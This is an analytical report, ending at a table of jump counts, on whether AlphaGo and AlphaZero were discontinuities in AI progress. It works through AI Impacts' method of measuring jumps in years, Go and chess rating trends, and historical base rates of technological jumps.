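# Does a sudden jump in one area of AI make jumps in other areas more likely?

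## The question and how a jump is measured

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence task by task. Chess programs have ratings, image classifiers have error rates, and language models have scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that many systems attempt. This report calls each area of work with its own measure of progress a front. Results on a front usually improve in modest steps, so extending the past curve gives a tolerable forecast. Occasionally a result seems to land far above the curve. Many people thought this had happened in board games when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero, a single program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. If they were right, should we expect jumps on other fronts too? If so, how many more, and on which fronts?

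### The AlphaZero argument

The best-known form of this question comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do roughly any intellectual work a human can. The group collected the reasons people give for expecting a sudden leap near AGI, including one titled "Awesome AlphaZero". According to this argument, if AlphaZero was a discontinuity, meaning a single advance far above what the past trend suggested, then similar technologies are unusually likely to produce discontinuities too.

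AI Impacts replied that if AlphaZero is the only such case among recent progress on many fronts, it is unclear that this one case raises the expectation of further jumps very much, and it does not indicate where else one should occur. The group had not checked whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity. It said it would think further discontinuities around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that some earlier effort had focused on.

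Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. AlphaZero's result was a real discontinuity, on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.
2. Other fronts resemble games in whatever respect made the jump possible.
3. The fronts on which people were watching for jumps, and saw none, are few enough for one case to matter.

The opening premise includes a clause about effort because a jump on a neglected measure mostly shows that few people had worked on it before. AI Impacts gives the deliberately silly example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, whose number could shoot up tomorrow if a rich person took an interest, with no change in marshmallow technology. If anyone had cared about the number before, it would not have been zero. AlphaZero's jump may be of this kind. The measure on which people most often called it discontinuous was the ability to play several games with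 a single system, and AI Impacts did not know whether anyone had put much work into that.

The premise about resemblance hides in the word "similar". If the relevant similarity is learning by self-play, the argument reaches fronts that have exact rules and cheap simulation, and perhaps no further. If it is the use of neural networks, it reaches nearly everything in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky took something like the wide reading in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), where he treated the Go results as evidence for rapid capability gains in general. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.)

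The remaining premise concerns the denominator, which is the number of fronts being watched. One jump among three closely watched fronts is a high frequency, but one among three hundred could happen occasionally whatever the field is like. AI Impacts' reply depends almost entirely on this point, yet its two conditions for changing its mind concern only whether the jump was real and whether people had worked on the measure. Somebody could grant both and still think the case counts for little because many other fronts had no jump.

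People also confuse the conclusion that there will be more jumps somewhere with the conclusion that there will be a jump on a particular front named in advance. In an invented example, fifty fronts each have an independent 2% chance of a jump in the coming year, so the chance of at least one jump is about 64%. If we double the chance on every front because of AlphaZero, which is a large revision, the chance of at least one jump rises to about 87%. That increase matters to someone planning for the field as a whole, but the chance on any particular front is still only 4%. Concluding that a particular front will see a jump requires a further reason that singles it out, such as a cause it shares with the games.

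AI Impacts also makes an argument that doesn't depend on counting fronts. Many people expect AI to progress discontinuously, and a confirmed case would suggest that their expectation is well founded, even if nobody has written down a good argument for it. The case could therefore raise the expectation of jumps by more than the change in their observed frequency would justify. This is reasonable, but it depends on whether those people saw the case coming. Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent of them, wrote in the MIRI post that he would not have predicted AlphaGo (DeepMind's earlier Go program) and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He concluded that reality was more extreme than his own view. He may be right, but his surprise is weak evidence that he and others could foresee jumps.

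The answer matters mostly for how to prepare for advanced AI. According to AI Impacts, a discontinuity on the way to AGI would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else), for a single deployment of a system to matter enormously, and for other very sudden events to occur. The first two arguably require a large discontinuity, so the case for planning around them is only as strong as the case for expecting one. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the post that introduced the collection of arguments, Grace (2018) thought that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely. She found none of the arguments very compelling, but added that she was probably missing things, since many people who had thought about the matter disagreed. The answer also affects research priorities.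 AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical trends that the group kept extending until 2020, notes that if a large discontinuity is coming, studying how to prepare or get warning makes more sense than working out when present trends will reach human-level ability.

### Size in years

To say that something was a discontinuity one has to say how big it was, and the natural units are useless for comparison. Nobody can weigh a gain of 300 rating points in Go against a gain of 300 tons in the displacement of ships. AI Impacts converts both into time: the size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that arrived all at once. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* the calculation for a steady, linear trend comes to this:

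size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

In the group's example, a measure stands at 600 units and grows by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, catching up with a trend does not count as a discontinuity, however dramatic it looks to the people who live through it. If a measure stands still for a hundred years and then makes up exactly the progress that the trend implied, the formula gives zero.

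For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation is done with logarithms and gives a different answer. If the 600-unit measure had been growing by a third of a percent a year, also about two units a year at that level, the step to 800 would represent about 86 years of growth and a discontinuity of about 81 years. The choice of curve makes little difference here because the growth is so slow, but it can make a huge difference. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of earlier warships. The warship data also fit a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a particular date, and AI Impacts puts the same ship only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

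Researchers therefore have to choose the curve, and the group's rules for doing so are mostly rules of thumb. They assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly show something else, and lean towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They use the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen stretch of data rather than fitting a line through all of it. A point can count as a jump only if there are at least two earlier points, since otherwise there is no trend for it to depart from.

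AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large, and uses "substantial" for both. Separately, a researcher judges whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning that the past trend was well formed and the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of it. For example, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, judged the jump to the Pyramid of Djoser robust. In the data she used, the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from five to thirteen metres when the pyramid reached 62.5 metres. The next record, the pyramid at Meidum, was also a large discontinuity, but she did not count it as robust because the trend was no longer clear after Djoser.

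These thresholds suit AI much less well than they suit ships and pyramids, because AI benchmarks do not last. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly half had saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close together, near the highest score reached so far, that the benchmark could no longer reliably distinguish them. The oldest benchmark was 114 months (nine and a half years) old, short of the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its lowest threshold.

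A ceiling on scores makes this measure less reliable. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 20% in the first year, the remaining 80 points equal eight years of progress at that rate, so even an immediate jump to a perfect score would fall short of a ten-year discontinuity. If the best score on another benchmark rises from 1% to 1.5% in the first year and to 30% in the second, the formula gives a discontinuity of 56 years. Yet the climb to 30% is not clearly more remarkable than a jump from 20% to 100%. The 56-year figure mainly reflects how slow progress was in the first year.

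A short record also provides little evidence for judging whether an advance was a jump. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, but it could compare AlexNet only with the previous two years of the contest. In chess, where the record is much longer, the group describes a 2007 advance as a discontinuity of a bit over five years, which is too small to meet any of the thresholds. For AI, it seems better to report the size of an advance and the length of the trend behind it than to ask whether it exceeds ten years of progress, because an advance worth three years of earlier progress would be large in an area whose benchmark is likely to be exhausted in two.

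A deeper problem with the vertical axis is that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability*. A higher score usually means a better model, but we can't tell how much better. His most vivid example uses the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates for each model. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. If ability is proportional to time horizon, then the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, two successive models from the company Anthropic, was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is between one and two doublings, much like other recent steps. Measuring jumps in years of progress has the same problem, because one has to draw the past trend on some scale before extending it. A jump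 that appears on every reasonable scale deserves more weight than one that appears on a single scale.

### Jumps, bends, steep lines and first scores

People use the word "jump" for at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

In a jump in level, the measure from earlier, which stands at 600 and grows by two units a year, rises to 800 at once and then goes back to growing by two a year. In a change of rate, it grows by 40 a year from now on. After five years it has reached about 800 either way, so anyone who takes a reading only every five years will see the same two points and calculate the same discontinuity. Five years later, the measure stands at about 810 after the jump in level and at 1,000 after the change of rate. AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and treats the faster pace as a new trend only after two in a row.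 This caution is sensible, but it means that a change of rate will often show up in the group's figures as one or more discontinuities.

Fast progress that follows the existing trend is not a discontinuity, however impressive the result. If the measure had been growing by 40 units a year all along, the trend would have predicted exactly 800. Much of the excitement about AI in any given year is about this kind of progress.

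Real curves combine these. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kind of curve best predicted later results from earlier ones, on that index and three other measures. On three of the four, the best fit was a pair of separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump in level and a trend two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a single straight line fit best and there was no sign of acceleration, though that measure had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. Epoch AI also reports that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first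 reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A forecaster therefore sees a break when extrapolating from 2023, but steep, steady progress when starting from the end of 2024.

Under the formula, a measure's first rise above zero is an infinitely large discontinuity, because the past rate of progress was zero. This happened when the first Xootr scooter left the factory and the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one. Every measure that starts at zero has such a jump, so AI Impacts leaves these cases out of its count. They are becoming common in AI because designers now make benchmarks hard on purpose. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best current models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark first appears. It also describes a suggestion by Ofir Press, creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three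 times as good as today's would still score zero. The first non-zero score on such a test will look like a sudden jump even if the models had been improving gradually.

AI Impacts suggests checking such cases against a broader and older measure. If a new ability is important, people have presumably been pursuing the same end by other means, and the record of those efforts should jump too. AlphaZero may have achieved the first serious score on "playing several games with one system". Strength at Go and strength at chess are much older measures, with decades of effort behind them, so a discontinuity would have to show up there.

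## Were the results in Go and other games real discontinuities?

Go is a natural place to start because people have been writing Go programs since the 1970s. There are two established ways to measure a program's strength. The Elo system turns results between players into ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games. Go players also use ranks (dan, for strong players) and handicap stones, which are free moves for the weaker side at the start of the game. One amateur rank is worth roughly one stone. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the DeepMind paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives the value of one dan on KGS, an internet Go server, as about 230 Elo points. With that gap, the stronger player should win about 79% of games.

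### From strong amateur to AlphaGo Zero

The best Go programs of 2014 played like strong amateurs. Zen had reached 5 dan on the KGS server in 2011, and Crazy Stone reached 6 dan in March 2014. Both used Monte Carlo tree search, a method dating from 2006. It evaluates a position by playing many quick, partly random games from there to the end, and tries the moves that have done best so far more often. Top professionals still beat the top programs after giving them a three-stone handicap, according to the University of Alberta's course notes *AlphaGo*.

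AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network proposes plausible moves, so the search can ignore most other moves. The value network estimates who is winning, which reduces the need to play games out to the end. DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. The best result from other groups was 44.4%. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind trained the value network on similar self-play games.

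Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five informal games at a faster pace. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In January 2017, another version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

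AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It used no human games and started from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

The same paper rates all four versions on one scale: 3,144 for the program that beat Fan, 3,739 for the one that beat Lee, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for Zero. Top human professionals are typically rated around 3,600 to 3,800, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026). DeepMind's program therefore went from clearly below the best people to a thousand points above them in fifteen months. The advance felt so sudden partly because top professionals span only a couple of hundred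 points, and a program that gains hundreds of points at a time will pass through that range almost at once.

### How many years ahead of the trend?

To calculate the size of the jump in years, we need the gap between AlphaGo and the earlier programs, which we can estimate in two ways. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, estimated that the version that beat Fan could give the best earlier programs four stones, according to Okun's report from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China. At 230 points a stone, the gap is about 920 points. The gap is larger if we use the tournament results. A program that scores 77% after giving four stones is about 210 points better than the stones alone imply, and the many-machine version scored 77% against the single-machine version, which adds another 210, for a total of about 1,340. A middle figure of 1,100 seems reasonable, with an error of a couple of hundred points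 either way.

The past rate of progress is harder to determine. Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s on, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). If that average includes AlphaGo, the rate before it was even lower. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the recent rate at about one amateur dan a year, or 230 points. But from 2011, when Zen reached 5 dan, to 2014, when Crazy Stone reached 6 dan, the rate was only about 80 points a year. The table applies the formula for size in years to each version at both the slow and fast rates.

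| Version | Date | Elo rating | Gain on previous best | Years ahead, at 84 points a year | Years ahead, at 230 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | about 1,100 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
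| All four together | March 2014 to October 2017 | | about 3,140 | 34 | 10 |

The first AlphaGo barely passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity when measured against the slow trend, and falls far short of it when measured against the fast trend. If the gap were 900 points instead of 1,100, it would miss the threshold on the slow trend too.

The size of the jump also depends on the scale. Silver put the version that beat Lee three stones ahead of the version that beat Fan, and Master three stones ahead of the Lee version. These steps are equal in stones, but the second is nearly twice as large in Elo points. If we count ten stones from the earlier programs to Master, and one stone a year for the old trend, Master was about seven years ahead. On the Elo scale, it was more than nine years ahead of the same trend. Silver warned that stones between programs may not convert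 into stones between people. One explanation professionals offered was that AlphaGo plays slowly when it is ahead.

### Was anyone surprised?

AlphaGo's developers wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had said so. Bostrom similarly thought that programs improving by one dan a year might beat the world champion in about ten years, around 2024. By that forecast, the win over Lee came eight years early. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called the Fan result a "large, sudden jump in strength".

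Brundage collected evidence on the other side in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the first game against Lee. Nobody had rigorously surveyed experts, and some well-placed people had expected a win much sooner. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was off by only one year.

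Yamashita and Bostrom extrapolated from past progress in computer Go three years apart, and their predicted dates for a computer win differ by about nine years. Yamashita presumably relied on the rapid gains that followed the invention of Monte Carlo tree search. According to Brundage, progress then slowed, so anyone who repeated the calculation shortly before AlphaGo would have predicted a later date, though he doubted it would have been ten or more years away.

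People often misremember the forecasts for the Lee match, which favored AlphaGo. On the eve of the match, the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65% and a 64% chance of winning. The surprise had come in January, when DeepMind announced the result against Fan. Surprise is also a poor substitute for a measured trend, since the people who were surprised may not have been following the trend.

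### Adjusting for hardware

Brundage expected the jump to shrink mainly because AlphaGo used much more computing power than earlier programs. The version that played Fan used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, while he could find no earlier program running on more than about 36 ordinary processors. Facebook's darkforest used up to 64 graphics processors but only eight ordinary ones. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo rated around 2,200 in DeepMind's tests, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. That version might not have beaten the newest Zen, which briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its developer added neural networks. Darkforest, which also used neural networks, had gained two or three dan in a few months. Go programs were therefore improving quickly before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo.

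In Thompson and colleagues' data, ten times the computing power goes with about 246 more Elo points in Go. The two kinds of processor are hard to compare, but if AlphaGo had, as a guess, a hundred times the computing power of its rivals, hardware would account for about 490 of the 1,100 points. The remaining 610 would put AlphaGo nearly six years ahead of the slow trend and one year ahead of the fast one.

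But this calculation removes hardware gains only from AlphaGo's result, and the earlier trend also includes gains from faster computers. If half of the trend's 84 points a year came from hardware, then software added only 42 a year, and 610 points would be about 13 years ahead of the software trend. Adjusting for hardware can therefore make the jump look bigger. How big it looks depends on whether we ask if AlphaGo was surprising given what DeepMind spent, or if its methods were surprisingly good compared with earlier improvements in method.

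The hardware argument is also weaker for the later versions. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while the version that beat Lee used 48. DeepMind (2017) puts the power rating of the chips at over 40,000 watts for the version that beat Fan, about 10,000 for the one that beat Lee, and only a small fraction of that for Master and Zero. In a separate test on a fixed set of training games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Training still took a lot of computation, since the 40-day run generated 29 million games. Brundage had written in advance that learning from self-play alone would be more impressive, and AlphaGo Zero learned that way.

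### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*.
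2. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried much. How often it visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, which are usually better than the network's own.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way and records the result, *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z* and **p** closer to **π**.

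Formally, training minimises

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and the last term discourages extreme values. The network learns to guess at a glance what the search found by working it out, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves still. Nothing in the loop is specific to one game except the rules. DeepMind used the same settings for all three, apart from scaling the random noise that makes the program try new moves.

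AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to update the network. It passed Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two hours of training, and Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four. After eight hours, it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. The Go version beat an AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40.

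A discontinuity depends on how far the finished program was ahead of the previous best, not on the four hours of training, which used thousands of chips. In chess, AlphaZero's lead was not very large. *Truth from Zero* (2017) points out that its 64–36 score against Stockfish, counting draws as half, corresponds to only about 100 Elo points. Chess programs have gained an average of 37.6 points a year since 1957, according to Thompson and colleagues, so the lead equals less than three years of progress, and some of that progress was already due in the time since Stockfish's last title.

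Even that margin is disputed. Stockfish had to spend one minute on every move, however easy or hard, and played without its usual library of openings or its tables of perfect endgame play. But Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale at the top level of chess, so 100 points there may reflect a larger improvement than 100 points in Go.

In Go, AlphaZero's 60–40 score is a lead of about 70 points over a version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had already surpassed. AlphaZero did not play the stronger 40-day version, so the match does not establish a new record. Shogi is the most promising candidate for a discontinuity of the three games, although people discuss it least. A score of 91–9 is worth about 400 points, which would be nearly eleven years of progress at the long-run chess rate but under five at the slow Go rate. Without a record of earlier shogi programs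 on a common scale, nobody can say which rate is closer to shogi's.

### Was "many games with one method" a measure anyone had worked on?

People had worked on general game playing before AlphaZero. Since 2005, programs have entered competitions in which they receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must soon play it without human help. The AlphaGo paper (Silver et al.) lists general game playing among the areas that Monte Carlo tree search had already advanced. But AlphaZero trained for hours on thousands of chips for each of three famous games, so its results can't be measured on the same scale as those of programs that had little time to prepare.

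The "single system" was also a shared learning method, with which DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Older methods had worked across games too. The best shogi programs used much the same search as the best chess programs, and similar techniques had produced superhuman play in checkers and Othello. Unlike AlphaZero, however, these methods needed people to build in knowledge of each game.

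Atari is a closer precedent. From 2013, DeepMind applied one learning method to many Atari video games, and Brundage reports that by early 2016 the median score across games was well above human level and the average was around six times human level. If we count the games that one learning method can play better than people, AlphaZero's three games do not look like a jump. They look more exceptional if we count only games that demand long lookahead, where fully general methods had not previously reached human level. But there were hardly any earlier results on that narrower measure.

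### Chess and image recognition

Computer chess shows that a dramatic event can fall on an ordinary trend. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its builders had planned for this by extrapolation, expecting about 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed. Thompson and colleagues later found a similar figure, 242 points, and computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in strength in their data.

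AI Impacts followed the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list from 1984 to 2018. The largest irregularity it found was an advance in 2007, which it put at a bit over five years of progress in one place and about four years in another. Either size is noticeable in such a regular series.

AlexNet is harder to judge, because there were only two earlier contests to compare it with. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% in 2012. On a linear trend, that is almost four years of progress in one, or a discontinuity of about three years. Even a perfect score would have been a discontinuity of slightly under ten years. The linear test therefore could not have found a ten-year jump, so its negative result is very little evidence against a discontinuity.

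### Verdicts

The first AlphaGo was probably ahead of its trend, by roughly three to twelve years, but it was not a robust discontinuity, because plausible readings of the earlier record give rates of progress that differ almost threefold, and one published extrapolation came within a year of the right date. There is much stronger evidence that the rate of progress increased. From October 2015 to October 2017, the best rating rose by about 1,000 points a year, at least four times as fast as before. This rise continued over several versions, while the hardware needed to play shrank.

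AlphaZero, which gave the argument its name, is a weaker example. Its chess result was equal to at most a couple of years of progress at the earlier rate, and its Go result was not shown to be a record. Its shogi result can't be judged until somebody assembles the earlier ratings. Chess from 1984 to 2018 had one small jump and no moderate one. AlexNet was a jump of about three years, but the trend it was measured against is too short to trust. Go is a better starting point for an argument from games to other areas of AI, and what happened there is better described as a sudden acceleration.

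## How often technologies jump, and whether jumps cluster

How much a jump in Go should surprise us depends on how often other technologies jump. If most long records of progress contain a jump, one in Go is unremarkable, and we should have expected some in AI even before AlphaGo. If jumps are very rare, a clear case would suggest that AI is unusual. The base rate is how often jumps occur in some class of trends, before we consider anything particular to the case. AI Impacts' study of historical trends is the most detailed attempt to find it.

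### How AI Impacts chose its trends

AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, some from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and others from a bounty offer of $50 to $500 per example (AI Impacts, 2015). The researchers then looked for a measure connected with each promising suggestion and gathered historical data on it. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas (Grace's post gives 37 in one place and 38 in another), including the tonnage of warships, deaths from syphilis and the ratings of chess programs.

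Whether researchers find a jump could depend on what they measure. For messages across the Atlantic, they measured the speed of sending 140 characters. Before 1858 the fastest way was by ship, which took over a week, so the first telegraph cable counts as a jump of 2,085 years. But that cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace points out that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Measuring the speed of sending a long report would therefore have shown no progress in 1858.

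### The counts

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. Thirty-nine of the jumps were large (a century or more), 20 were robust (clear breaks with the earlier trend), and 14 were both. Some events produced jumps in more than one trend, so the 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 that were both large and robust came from ten.

Those ten events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), the longest suspension span grew from 176 metres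 in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which is over 130 years of progress at that rate.

Some famous innovations are missing from the list. Penicillin produced no jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor and Grace did not count the jump as robust. Particle accelerators and telecommunications bandwidth progressed smoothly.

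AI Impacts expresses the frequency of robust large jumps in several ways, and they give very different impressions:

- 32% of the trends had at least one.
- The average trend had 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years.
- On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were robust large jumps.
- On average, 14% of all the progress in a trend came from them.

The second and third figures have very different implications for AI. If a front sets five new records a year, the figure per data point implies about a 7% chance of a robust large jump each year, while the figure per year implies 0.1%. Most of the historical trends went years without a new record, so it isn't clear which figure applies better to a field that produces new models every month. The yearly rate also depends on how it is averaged. AI Impacts gets 0.001 by averaging the rates of the individual trends. When it pools the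 years of all the trends, it gets about 0.0002 discontinuities per year, because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any data.

The 14% figure seems the most useful for judging whether a particular milestone will arrive suddenly. If a milestone could fall anywhere along the path of progress, it has roughly a 14% chance of falling inside a robust large jump.

### Is this too high?

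AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. That is surely the right default, since a sample chosen partly by searching for jumps will contain too many of them.

The bound may be tighter than it sounds, though. The researchers covered some trends for only part of their history and will have missed jumps outside those periods. People also turned out to be bad at picking out jumps, which is partly why Katja Grace changed her mind about how common they are. AI Impacts had earlier written that jumps of more than about ten years "seem to be rare" on measures people care about. By 2020 Grace thought they were more common than that, but still not very common.

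She explains that people's early suggestions often turned out to be continuous, and she took the shortage of good cases as a sign that few existed. Later the group received better suggestions and also found many jumps where it was not particularly looking for them. She concluded that the search had been ineffective, so its early failures were weak evidence that jumps were scarce. She also cites the group's later, more systematic method, which detected many jumps that don't look remarkable to the naked eye, though she is unsure how much these matter.

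The argument about the search seems right to me, but it only removes a reason to think that jumps are rare. To estimate how often they happen, we need a sample of technologies chosen without regard to whether they jumped.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to estimate how often technologies jump. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the list.

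To compare this with AI Impacts' 32%, Sempere guessed that a third of his big cases would prove robust and large if someone investigated them properly. That leaves 4 of the 50, or 8%, which he rounds to 10%. Some evidence supports the guess. A researcher from the AI Impacts study replied that eight technologies were on both lists. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all robust and large. As Sempere says, eight cases are too few to settle much.

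The AI Impacts researcher also objected that some of the 50 entries, such as robotics, are very broad, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad field contains many technologies and is likely to have had a jump somewhere, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower. Sempere checked this by splitting his list into broad and narrow entries. Big jumps occurred in 24% of each group, although medium ones were more common in the broad entries (29% against 10%). The objection does not seem to affect the main figure, at least on his ratings.

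A bigger problem is that some of the cases he counted may not be jumps. Radar is one of his big cases because wartime funding produced a rapid series of versions, each better than the last, but that sounds more like a change of rate than a jump in level. He also suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many discontinuities. But he thought AI Impacts' standard of robustness was too strict, since it excludes cases such as the printing press, where the jump was probably real but the data are ambiguous.

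Sempere also estimated that big jumps, leaving out printing, came on average 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. He converts this to about a 1% chance of a big jump each year. But the average includes only technologies that did jump, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. For a technology about which we know nothing else, he therefore multiplies the 1% by the 10% chance that it ever has a robust large jump, which gives 0.1% a year. AI Impacts got the same figure for its average trend, but I wouldn't read much into the agreement, since one sample was selected for jumps and the other estimate relies on a guess.

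For AI, he raised the chance of ever having such a jump from 10% to 30%, and the yearly rate to 2% if it does. He said that these adjustments were not principled. One reason he suggested was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity, but commenters argued that it had continued the existing trend. He may have tripled his estimate for the whole field partly because of one doubtful case, which resembles the AlphaZero argument.

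I estimate that roughly one technology in ten has a robust large jump at some point in its history, though one in thirty or one in five would not surprise me.

### Do trends that have jumped once jump again?

AI Impacts' figures seem to support opposite answers to whether a technology that has jumped once is likely to jump again. Of the 20 trends with any jump of ten years or more, 14 (70%) had another, but of the 12 trends with a robust large jump, only two (17%) had another.

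Neither percentage means much until we know what chance alone would produce. The standard comparison is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If trends have λ jumps each on average, the chance that a particular trend has exactly *k* jumps is

e^(−λ) · λ^k ÷ k!

With 88 jumps in 38 trends, λ is 2.32. The chance that a trend has no jumps is e^(−2.32), or about 0.10, so we would expect about four of the 38 trends to have none, but 18 had none. AI Impacts did not make this comparison. We calculated the expected numbers in the table from its counts.

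| Kind of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one: found (expected) | Trends with two or more: found (expected) | Share of jumping trends that jumped again: found (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of ten years or more | 88 | 20 (34) | 14 (26) | 70% (75%) |
| Large | 39 | 15 (24) | 10 (10) | 67% (43%) |
| Robust | 20 | 16 (16) | 4 (4) | 25% (24%) |
| Robust and large | 14 | 12 (12) | 2 (2) | 17% (17%) |

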